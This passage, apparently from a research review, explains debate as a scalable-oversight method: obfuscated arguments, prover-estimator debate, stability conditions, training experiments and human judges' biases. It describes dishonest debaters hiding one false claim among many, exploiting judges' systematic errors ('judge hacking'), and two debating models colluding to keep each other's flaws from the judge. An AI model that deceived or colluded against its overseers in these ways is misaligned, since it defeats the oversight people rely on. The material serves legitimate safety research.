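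The paper concludes that a million-bit question needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is closer to a minimum than a typical figure, since a judging calculation with a trillion gates would need up to 43 bits by the formula above. Even 43 is a small number, but it doesn't measure human effort. An expert might need a day to decide a single bit, such as whether a clinical trial has a serious flaw.

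The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debates between real language models need so few queries. The less the judge reads, the more the verdict depends on Bob, because the judge has almost no chance of noticing the faulty gate if Bob overlooks it.

### Steps that need human judgement

A logic gate has a correct output, but many steps in real arguments depend on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent that judgement as an *oracle*, which a program can consult without seeing how it works. The debaters predict what people would say at each step, and the judge asks real people only about the step in dispute.

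Their example is a meta-analysis (a study that combines earlier studies) of whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to exclude any study with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one and predicts that three quarters of people would call it flawed. Bob objects, so the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins. The protocol therefore rewards Alice for accurately predicting what people will judge, even if they are wrong about the study.

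Because opinions vary, the guarantee is weaker here. Small biases that Bob cannot prove might add up over a long argument and change the conclusion. The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the argument can be to them. If shifting the judgements by up to one percentage point can shift the probability of the final answer by at most K points, the number of human judgements required grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. For a million-step argument, the method saves effort only if K is well below 1,000.

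The honest debater now wins at least 60% of the time instead of always. A majority verdict over 101 debates would be right about 98% of the time. A version of this theorem has also been checked in Lean.

The number of human judgements can be fixed and still be very large. If the conclusion depends directly on a single judgement, K is 1, and the constants in the published protocol would require about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. A tighter proof could reduce that number, but the protocol also requires the judge to measure opinion to within a sixth of a percentage point, which alone would take a few hundred thousand answers.

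The same framework can bring an assumption into the debate. Alice proposes a plan and justifies every part of it, instead of agreeing on a procedure beforehand, and Bob can attack any step of the justification. In the hospital's case, she would have to defend using the Poisson calculation, so Bob could dispute the claim that patients arrive independently. The theorem covers such debates only if people could check the entire justification, given enough time.

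### Why independence is harder to check than arithmetic

Some of the dispute about independence is arithmetic. Suppose the hospital has two years of daily counts from a similar ward, with an average of 16 patients and a variance of 32. If Alice claims the variance is 16, Bob can trace her error to a single day in about ten rounds, and the judge can look up that day. This works as long as neither debater can alter the records.

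If patients arrived independently and the average never changed, two years of counts would almost never have a variance as high as 32. But Alice can argue instead that the average is 12 patients for half the year and 20 for the other half, and that patients arrive independently in both seasons. Chance would then contribute 16 to the variance and the seasonal change another 16, for a total of 32.

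The debaters can test this by looking at the busy season alone, where the variance should be about 20 if Alice is right. But eventually they will reach questions they cannot answer from the records. The new ward has no history, so the judge has to decide whether the old ward is similar enough and whether the next two years will be like the last two. Good debaters can help the judge identify these questions, but the verdict then depends on how well the judge answers them.

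The judge may not need to settle all of this to choose the number of beds. With 24 beds, the hospital would fall short on 7.9% of days if arrivals follow the seasonal pattern and on 7.7% if they cluster, so the judge can reject the 24-bed plan without finding out whether patients arrive independently.

### Can developers make the premises hold?

Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, including Irving, argue in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that debate could solve *outer alignment*, the problem of making a model's training reward match what its developers want. This would require exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. An exploration guarantee is an assurance that training has not missed strategies much better than those it found, so it would be a practical substitute for optimal play.

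People disagree about whether developers can meet conditions like these. Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) is a written version of the debate. Yudkowsky began by saying that superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, is probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, a new organisation, signalled that he strongly disagreed.

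Yudkowsky's opening position is compatible with the theorems about debate, because even if every proof is correct, a company still has to find accurate judges, train its debaters well and recognise arguments that they cannot handle. Someone who doubts that institutions can do this should also doubt that the theorems' premises will hold in practice.

Another of Yudkowsky's reported views bears on whether debaters would oppose each other. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), the programmer George Hotz wrote that they disagreed about a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. By Hotz's account, Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AIs could cooperate in this game, while Hotz thinks they could not.

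A strict debate can become a prisoner's dilemma if the models also care about something outside the debate. Suppose each model knows of a serious flaw in the other's argument. A win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and each model values keeping both flaws hidden at 0.3. If both stay silent, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If only one reveals the other's flaw, it wins and gets 1. If both reveal the flaws, each can expect 0.5.

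Ordinary self-interest would lead both models to speak, so the judge would hear about both flaws. Models that could cooperate as Yudkowsky expects would stay silent. If they valued keeping the flaws hidden at more than 0.5, they could stay silent even without that ability, because each would do better by staying silent if it expected the other to. Two copies of the same model may cooperate especially easily, since each can expect the other to make the same choice.

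Using only one model would remove the risk that two debaters collude. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had models compete partly because the main theorems about proofs from a single untrusted source fail when a calculation can consult an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient single-model protocols for such calculations, so a judge may not always need a second debater.

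## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

An honest debater can sometimes prove that a conclusion is false but can't say which step of the argument for it is wrong. Under many debate rules the honest side then loses, because the judge considers only the step the debaters end up disputing. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in debates between people, after changing the rules to stop several simpler ways of cheating.

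### Debates between people

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates from late 2019 in which people who understood physics well stood in for highly capable AI models. One debater defended the right answer to a puzzle from the book *Thinking Physics*, the other defended a wrong answer, and a judge who found the puzzle confusing had to choose. One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In the early debates, people wrote whatever they liked in short messages. This did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate.

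Dishonest debaters often avoided answering. One pretended not to understand a question about ice of uneven density and replied with a different one. Others set the problem up incorrectly and then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. The honest debater made no progress by attacking those claims one at a time.

The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters argue for their own answer in two to four short claims and object to the other's claims. Each later round is about one disputed objection from the round before, until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle. Whoever wins that last dispute wins the debate. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) described a further rule against misleading set-ups, which lets a debater dispute whether the claims together support the answer.

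Narrowing the dispute made ambiguous wording more useful to dishonest debaters. One argued that when trapped air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water as it sinks, or the ice and the air together, which displace the same amount as before. The debater used the first meaning when the opponent denied that displacement increases, and the second when the opponent denied that the tub overflows. Explaining this to a judge in 250 characters was very difficult.

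The remedy was to let each debater cross-examine earlier copies of its opponent, which the system saves whenever the opponent makes a statement. A copy has no record of the later debate, so it cannot choose a meaning to suit whichever part of the argument is now under attack. If its definition of "displacement" covers only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If the definition includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so they went back to the earlier statement, clarified it and replayed the debate from there, which required some good faith.

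Questioning a copy of a debater from earlier in the debate is useful for checking assumptions, because people often state them loosely. In the hospital debate, Alice could say that patients "arrive independently" and mean all year round when she uses the Poisson calculation, but only within each season when Bob brings up the high variance. A copy of Alice from the start of the debate would have to choose one meaning before knowing which objection was coming.

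Barnes and Christiano also had to change the scoring, adopting a rule that heavily penalises overconfidence when a claim turns out to be false. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will nearly always look better than one who says 98%, because the claim will nearly always turn out to be true. Under the new rule, the penalty in the other cases is large enough that reporting 98% gives a higher score on average.

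These rules did not help when Barnes argued both sides of a puzzle about two pipes squirting water. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction it would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but couldn't find the mistake.

### Hiding one false claim among a thousand

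Both debaters may know that an argument contains a flaw, but neither can feasibly locate it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published number 617 digits long. A quick test shows that it is composite, meaning it has divisors other than 1 and itself, but does not reveal them. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the divisors of such numbers quickly, and the RSA encryption system depends on this.

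Suppose a number of this kind is the product of two large primes, but a dishonest Alice says it is prime. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so Alice divides the possible divisors up to the square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each contains no divisor. She chooses the ranges so that, as far as anyone can tell, the divisor is equally likely to be in any of them. The number would be prime if all 1,000 claims were true, but exactly one is false.

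Bob knows this because he has run the test. But if he must name the false claim, he can only guess, and 999 times out of 1,000 he picks a true one and loses. If the range he picks is too long for the judge to check, Alice splits it into 1,000 smaller ranges and Bob has to guess again. If Bob could always pick the right range, he would reach the divisor after about 100 rounds, so winning this way is as hard as factoring the number.

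Barnes and Christiano did not expect this argument to fool a real judge. Bob could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its divisors, so his failure to find any proves little. But they could build arguments with the same weakness for every physics question they were studying.

In their recipe, Alice defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems about 50% likely. She asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but which one depends on whether A is true. She then splits each in the same way, using new uncertain statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and exactly one is false, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

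Honest arguments can look much like flawed ones. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments about physics, and each had around 30 statements when it was less than half finished. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about 4 percentage points (100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a statement to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

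A judge cannot reliably recognise an obfuscated argument by checking whether it matches how the debater reached the answer. Experts often rely on intuitions that a layperson cannot check, so an honest debater may also have to construct an argument that differs from their own reasoning. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when random checking would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must therefore be either small or robust enough that only a large number of flaws could overturn it.

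### Replacing the accusation with probabilities

Prover-estimator debate removes the requirement to name the false claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving developed the procedure with Georgios Piliouras and describe it in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
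3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking into account how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. That subclaim becomes the claim under debate. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until a person can judge the claim directly.

Alice earns money, so to speak, by correctly predicting Bob's errors. Her reward in each round is

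weight × direction × (outcome − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". In the last round, the outcome is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not. In earlier rounds, a random draw from Bob's new probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and the outcome is whatever they imply about the claim above them. This exposes any mismatch between Bob's probability for a claim and the probabilities he gives its subclaims. Later rounds carry more weight. Alice also gets a small starting reward to the extent that Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

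In the prime number example, Bob says the number is certainly not prime. He says exactly one of the 1,000 ranges contains a divisor, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each of Alice's claims therefore has a probability of 0.999, but the probability that all of them are true is zero. Bob has to say how the claims depend on one another, because treating them as independent would imply a 37% chance that they are all true.

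Alice now has to find an error in these numbers. If she picks a range and says 0.999 is too low, she gains 0.001 in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the range has no divisor, and loses 0.999 in the remaining case. On average she gains nothing. To do better she would need to know something about where the divisor is, and the protocol assumes that Bob can work out whatever she can. Replying to a comment on the proposal, Irving confirmed that this assumption fails if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob. Her arguments could then contain flaws that she knows how to exploit and he cannot detect.

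### Why a true claim can lose

Bob can give the same answer when Alice is right. Suppose the number is prime, so all 1,000 claims are true, and a person could check any one range but nobody has time to check them all. Bob still says that the number is composite and that each claim has a probability of 0.999. His numbers are consistent with one another, and the largest error Alice can find in them is 0.001.

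Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly the rewards grow. If the weights increase by a factor of 4 each round and there is a single round of splitting, the starting reward is worth 1/16, the consistency check 1/4 and the human verdict 1. If Bob agrees that the number is prime, Alice gets the starting reward of 1/16, or 0.0625. If he denies it, she gets 0.001. Bob loses what Alice gains, so he is better off lying.

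An argument that can survive a few errors is harder to deny. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. To deny the claim, Bob has to say that at least 17 of the 66 don't support it. Even if he spreads that doubt evenly, he can give each of the 66 only a 74% chance of supporting it. Alice picks one, the judge confirms that it supports the claim, and she gains 0.26.

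| Alice's argument for a true claim | Her reward if Bob agrees | Her reward if Bob denies it |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 subclaims must be true | 0.0625 | 0.001 |
| Most of 99 papers must support it, and 66 do | 0.0625 | 0.26 |

This is the reason for the *stability* condition. An argument is stable to degree ρ if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. For the papers ρ is just under 4, and for the 1,000 ranges it is 1,000. Increasing the rewards by a factor of 1,000 per round would protect the honest Alice in the second case too, but her starting reward would be one millionth. Training would then need about 1,000 debates to produce a useful signal, which is no better than checking the ranges one by one.

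The prover needs only one stable argument, so a different one may solve the problem. The Miller-Rabin test, a well-known test for primes, starts from a randomly chosen number. A prime always passes, while an odd composite passes at most a quarter of the time. Alice can run the test 99 times and claim that most runs passed. For a prime, all 99 pass, so 50 would have to be wrong to overturn the result, and ρ is about 2. The judge can check any single run, provided everyone accepts the mathematics behind the test.

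When the prover cannot find a stable argument, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it still doesn't reward lying, which is why Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. An auditor should therefore give survival more weight than rejection. If 40% of true assumptions and 5% of false ones survive such a debate, an auditor who starts out 50% confident in an assumption should become 89% confident if it survives, but drop only to 39% if it is rejected.

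### What the theorems require

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues corrected the original theorems in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026). The first version defined stability using each subclaim's conditional probability given the answers to earlier ones. This matters in the example above, where Bob says exactly one of 1,000 claims is false. The last claim then has a probability of 0.999 on its own, but zero if the first 999 are true. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability, so Bob counts as only slightly wrong about every claim.

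Both theorems concern yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, yes or no, has a proof that a program could check in polynomial time by consulting human judgement. The question must break down repeatedly into a fixed number q of subclaims, and everyone must agree on how to combine the answers. The theorems also assume that the human judgements at the bottom of this breakdown are correct.

The usefulness theorem also requires that Alice have a single strategy that correctly answers the question and every subclaim, and that her argument be stable. If each condition fails for at most a share γ of the questions, then on at least a share 1 − 2γ of them, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however powerful. Here d is the number of times she splits a claim. In the example with one split and ρ = 4, this bound is the 0.0625 in the table.

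The safety theorem requires neither condition. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below

(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η can be as small as one likes, although a smaller η requires a bigger Bob. His size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d² ÷ η², where n is the length of the question, and he can consult Alice's strategy as he computes. With ten subclaims at each step, the factor 2^(3q) is already about a billion. For 1,000 subclaims it has more than 900 digits, so the theorem is practical only if Alice splits claims into a few parts at a time. That would not make the prime number argument stable, because three rounds of ten have a combined sensitivity of 10 × 10 × 10, which is 1,000 again.

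Together, the theorems show that Alice answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly if each of the two conditions fails on at most 1% of questions and training brings the models close enough to a Stackelberg equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response to it. Developers could tell whether training had worked from Alice's average reward, which can approach the honest level only if most of her answers are right.

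The theorems support the distinction between usefulness and safety, but their safety guarantee is limited. It covers Alice's average reward over many questions, so she could still win a particular debate with a false assumption. It also requires a good enough Bob, whom the proof constructs by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers. Computing those answers would take exponential time, so the proof shows that such a Bob exists but doesn't give developers a feasible way to train one.

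In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol does not handle the original examples, and the stability condition excludes arguments in which every step must be correct. Irving agreed and said he wanted more experiments with human participants and datasets designed to reveal obfuscation.

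### Letting the estimator object to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that makes the restriction explicit. After Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob can either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses immediately, or choose a subclaim at random and continue the debate about that.

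The measure of sensitivity is again ρ, now defined exactly. Each subclaim gets a weight, so that any set of subclaims whose failure would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. Bob then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

| Argument | Weights | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 subclaims must be true | 1 for each | 1,000 |
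| Most of 99 papers must agree, and 66 do | 1/17 for each of the 66 | 3.9 |
| Most of 99 papers must agree, and 50 do | 1 for each of the 50 | 50 |

The papers come from an example by Li and colleagues in which the debaters dispute whether a statistical modelling assumption is justified. If Alice falsely says that 66 papers support it, she must be misrepresenting at least 17 of them, and Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of those. If she says that 50 do, a single false claim could be enough to change the majority, so he might have to check all 50. Bob only needs to understand how her argument is structured, not which papers she has misrepresented.

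If each paper's support depends on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more, there are about 970,000 items at the lowest level. With ρ = 4 at every level, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false conclusion, and about 190 debates would expose it 95% of the time. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins all of them, so a single loss is enough to reject her claim.

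This guarantee is stronger than the earlier one because it holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people for judgements and uses no information about how they reach them. In the three-level example, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 human judgements. This means Barnes and Christiano were close to correct, at least for protocols of this kind, in suspecting that one can trust only arguments that would survive random checking.

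### An attempt to train the models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator were separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and checked the final subclaims several times, and the majority verdict decided the result.

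Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each question in a batch. The estimator learned after every iteration from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's verdict of 0 or 1. The prover learned only every fifth iteration, at most about 20 times. Its updates used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

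Neither model improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model's stayed almost flat, so an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters had similar trouble. The largest took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory to complete 120 iterations.

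Guan and Hou describe the models as settling into degenerate strategies, which either exploit the estimator's weaknesses or produce debates with no useful information. Their results support the second better, since the prover barely changed in training and so had not learned to exploit the estimator. In a sample debate after training the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level. An estimator that always gives 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the truth is, so it can avoid large penalties without understanding the passage.

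They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what the models can learn through training, and say that it isn't simply a matter of scale. This claim goes further than the evidence allows, since they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. The experiment also differed from the theory because the estimator learned from the judge's labels instead of trying to minimise the prover's reward, and because nothing ensured that the prover's arguments were stable or even coherent.

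The theorems cover the case where Bob responds well to Alice, and these models never reached that point, so the experiment provides almost no evidence against the theorems. It does show that some basic problems must be solved before the protocol is useful, such as getting models to produce subclaims that bear on the original claim. The debates were also shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment could not show whether the protocol stops obfuscation. Guan and Hou suggest testing that only after the judge's labels are reliable and the estimator gives sensible probabilities.

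### Which assumptions have stable support?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that most important claims may fall into two groups: mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, and scientific findings, which usually rest on many noisy observations. If so, debaters could prove the mathematical parts in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Doubly-efficient debate can also handle long calculations, but Alice has to write out every step.

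The hospital's plan contains both kinds of claim. The evidence that patients do not arrive independently could include two years of counts from a similar ward, records from other hospitals, outbreak reports and studies of road accidents. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the others would still support the claim. The calculation that 24 beds fall short on 2.2% of days is right only if every addition is right, but a computer can check the additions.

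The claim that 24 beds are enough is harder to classify. It might need five premises: that average demand is 16, that the average will stay the same, that patients arrive independently, that the ward can use every bed and that the arithmetic is right. All five are essential, so ρ is 5. That is manageable, because if any are false, checking one at random has at least a one in five chance of finding a false one. But if each premise depends on five others, and each of those on five more, ρ reaches 125. Debate can therefore handle a few essential assumptions but has serious difficulty with a long argument made up entirely of them.

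Some knowledge may not fit either group. Barnes mentions unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate a language without seeing any translated examples. The model might correctly infer what a sentence means from patterns across millions of other sentences, yet have no short argument for its translation that a person could follow.

Several lines of evidence make an argument stable only if their errors are sufficiently independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but left open whether a human judge can tell that evidence is independent. Suppose each of 99 papers has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is far less than one in a billion. If they all use the same dataset and are wrong only when it is faulty, the chance is 10%, and adding more papers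 that use the dataset doesn't reduce it.

Smaller correlations matter too. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* applies the standard result that n pieces of evidence whose errors have a correlation of c are worth about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 99 papers are worth about nine independent ones. Checking papers individually would not reveal the correlation, because each one is still wrong only 10% of the time.

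Scientists who combine studies often test their conclusions by leaving out one study at a time. This shows whether a conclusion depends on a single study, but not whether it depends on a source that several studies share. If four hospitals all use the same admissions software, which records patients in hourly batches, arrivals will look clustered in all four sets of records, and they will still look clustered when any one hospital is left out. A critic should instead group the evidence by shared source, such as the software that recorded it, and leave out each group in turn.

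## How a judge's errors let a false assumption win

Debate also depends on the judge being right about the smallest parts of an argument. If the judge doesn't recognise a false assumption as false, an honest debater may point it out and still lose.

### Random and systematic errors

If a judge is right 70% of the time and the mistakes are random lapses of attention, a majority of 11 such judges would be right 92% of the time. Adding judges improves accuracy because their lapses are independent.

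A systematic error pushes judgments in the same direction each time. In the hospital debate, patients who are strangers may still have linked arrivals, because they can catch the same flu or travel on the same coach. A judge may overlook this and reason that strangers must arrive independently. If 70% of people reason this way, a majority vote of 11 judges will be wrong 92% of the time.

Winning by exploiting a judge's errors, instead of by being right, is called *judge hacking*. Carro and colleagues cite an argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Debates that narrow to a single claim seem especially vulnerable, because one mistaken ruling on that claim decides the whole debate. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement among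 five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Irving proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The remedy assumes that people answer all but a small share ε of questions correctly, though nobody knows which ones they get wrong.

A judge's error rate depends on which questions the judge is asked. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards the other 1%, and the judge would then be wrong every time. More generally, if debates make some questions up to k times as common as usual, the error rate can be up to k times as high. With a usual error rate of 1% and k = 30, it could reach 30%.

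Testing judges on ordinary questions is therefore not enough. Developers can run the trained debaters and collect the questions that judges actually face, but they still need to know the right answers. They would also have to repeat this after further training, since the debaters may have found new weak spots in the judges.

In Irving's remedy, Alice argues for a statement and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may replace the judge's answers on a share ε of questions with whatever he likes. If the judge's mistakes make up no more than that share, Bob can correct all of them, so Alice cannot win by exploiting them. With perfect play on both sides, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors in an ε share of the answers.

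This is similar to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. If Alice's whole case depends on whether the old ward resembles the new one, Bob can override the answer, and she loses even if she is right.

Bob needs a consistent rule for which answers to override, and that rule could be far too large to write down. As in cross-examination, Irving would use a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, made after the debate's main question is known. The system asks Cliff about each smaller question separately and resets him every time. It also tests him on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't override too many. But Cliff has to work out in advance which questions the judge would get wrong. Irving did not know how to let him do this gradually, and was unsure how much of the guarantee would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

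One reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no known answers to compare with the judge's. Someone replied that paying teams of experts to spend much longer on some of the questions would give a rough estimate. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops doing useful work and then lower it slightly. That method chooses ε to keep the system useful, and the judge's real error rate may be higher.

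The second problem concerns narrow topics. Bed planning surely accounts for less than 1% of the questions people normally meet, so if Bob can override 1% of those, he can override every answer about beds. Alice could then never win a debate about the ward, even when she is right. If the 1% instead refers to questions that come up in debates about beds, she has a chance, but someone then has to show that judges get 99% of those questions right, even when a dishonest debater chooses them.

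### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models were reliably more persuasive than the human experts, who included professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

Debate differs because an equally skilled model argues the other side. As a rough model,

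judge's leaning towards Alice = evidence for her side + (Alice's skill − Bob's skill) + judge's bias towards her side

If the two debaters are equally skilled, the middle term is zero however persuasive they are. In one-sided persuasion there is no Bob, so all of Alice's skill counts. But having an opponent doesn't remove the last term, and a debater who knows the judge's biases can choose arguments that increase it.

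*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such arguments work when the other side can reply. In the study, 369 people each read one debate in which two models accused different suspects in a detective story. The models could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, using an early framing, logical fallacies, professional jargon or extra length. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

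The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If only dishonest debaters used these techniques, a judge who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 51% of the time. Estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but there were too few judges to show that any one of them worked. The longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so any effect they had may not be due to length alone.

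Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so their result describes techniques selected for swaying judges rather than typical ones. This selection is reasonable for studying judge hacking, since training could also select for whatever sways the judge.

After giving their verdicts, only 30% of people correctly identified the biased side, and 11% identified the manipulation technique. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the bias may have helped them resist it, or people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

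Speaking order may have mattered more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and every debate about a given story used the same order, so this compares two stories with two others. The first speaker won about 60% of the time in both pairs, which suggests a real preference. A system can easily deal with this bias by choosing the order at random for each judge. The preference then no longer favours either side consistently, and a vote among several judges can average it out.

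### Judges who already hold a view

An honest debater may also have to overcome what the judge believed beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 judges who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued from reference sources for three rounds, and judges could ask them questions. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

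| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the consensus | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate's advantage in final accuracy was 15.2 points among judges who accepted the consensus. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

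A persuasive model can mislead judges more easily when it has no opponent. Consensus-accepting judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of all consultancies and 8.6% of all debates. When a consultant argued against a correct answer that one of these judges had given, the judge kept it only 39.5% of the time.

Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, but still not very informative. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is slightly worse than the judges did after debates and better than they did after consultancies.

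The two groups began with almost the same accuracy, so general scepticism about COVID-19 made little difference to how well people judged these claims. The experiment is good evidence that debate can help people with different outlooks, but weaker evidence that it can overcome a false belief that is causing someone's mistakes.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied the belief that a model is probably right, which almost any auditor of a capable model will hold. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

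GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants' final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. On average, their research made them more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong, although their confidence rose more when the answers were right.

Their explanations suggest this happened because many participants treated finding no objection to the answer as support for it, although they could easily have missed one in these specialised fields. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

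In a full debate, the opponent would state the objection outright. Recchia and colleagues did not test this, but in a preliminary experiment with 192 participants, they showed some people one argument for each answer. Those who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not. The model alone, an earlier one than GPT-4, scored 75%. Ideally, judges would not know which side the model under examination favours, so an auditor checking an assumption in a finished report would assess the assumption before reading the report's conclusion.

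### Correcting an answer without correcting the belief behind it

Carro and colleagues came closest to testing whether debate can correct an underlying assumption. For each of ten scientific and technological developments, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, along with a true and a false general belief. They arranged for about half the judges to begin with the false belief.

For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the false statement that US policy in the 1970s concentrated on exploratory research over the true statement that it restricted an existing market. This general belief works like an unstated assumption because it affects the answer even though the debate is about the policy.

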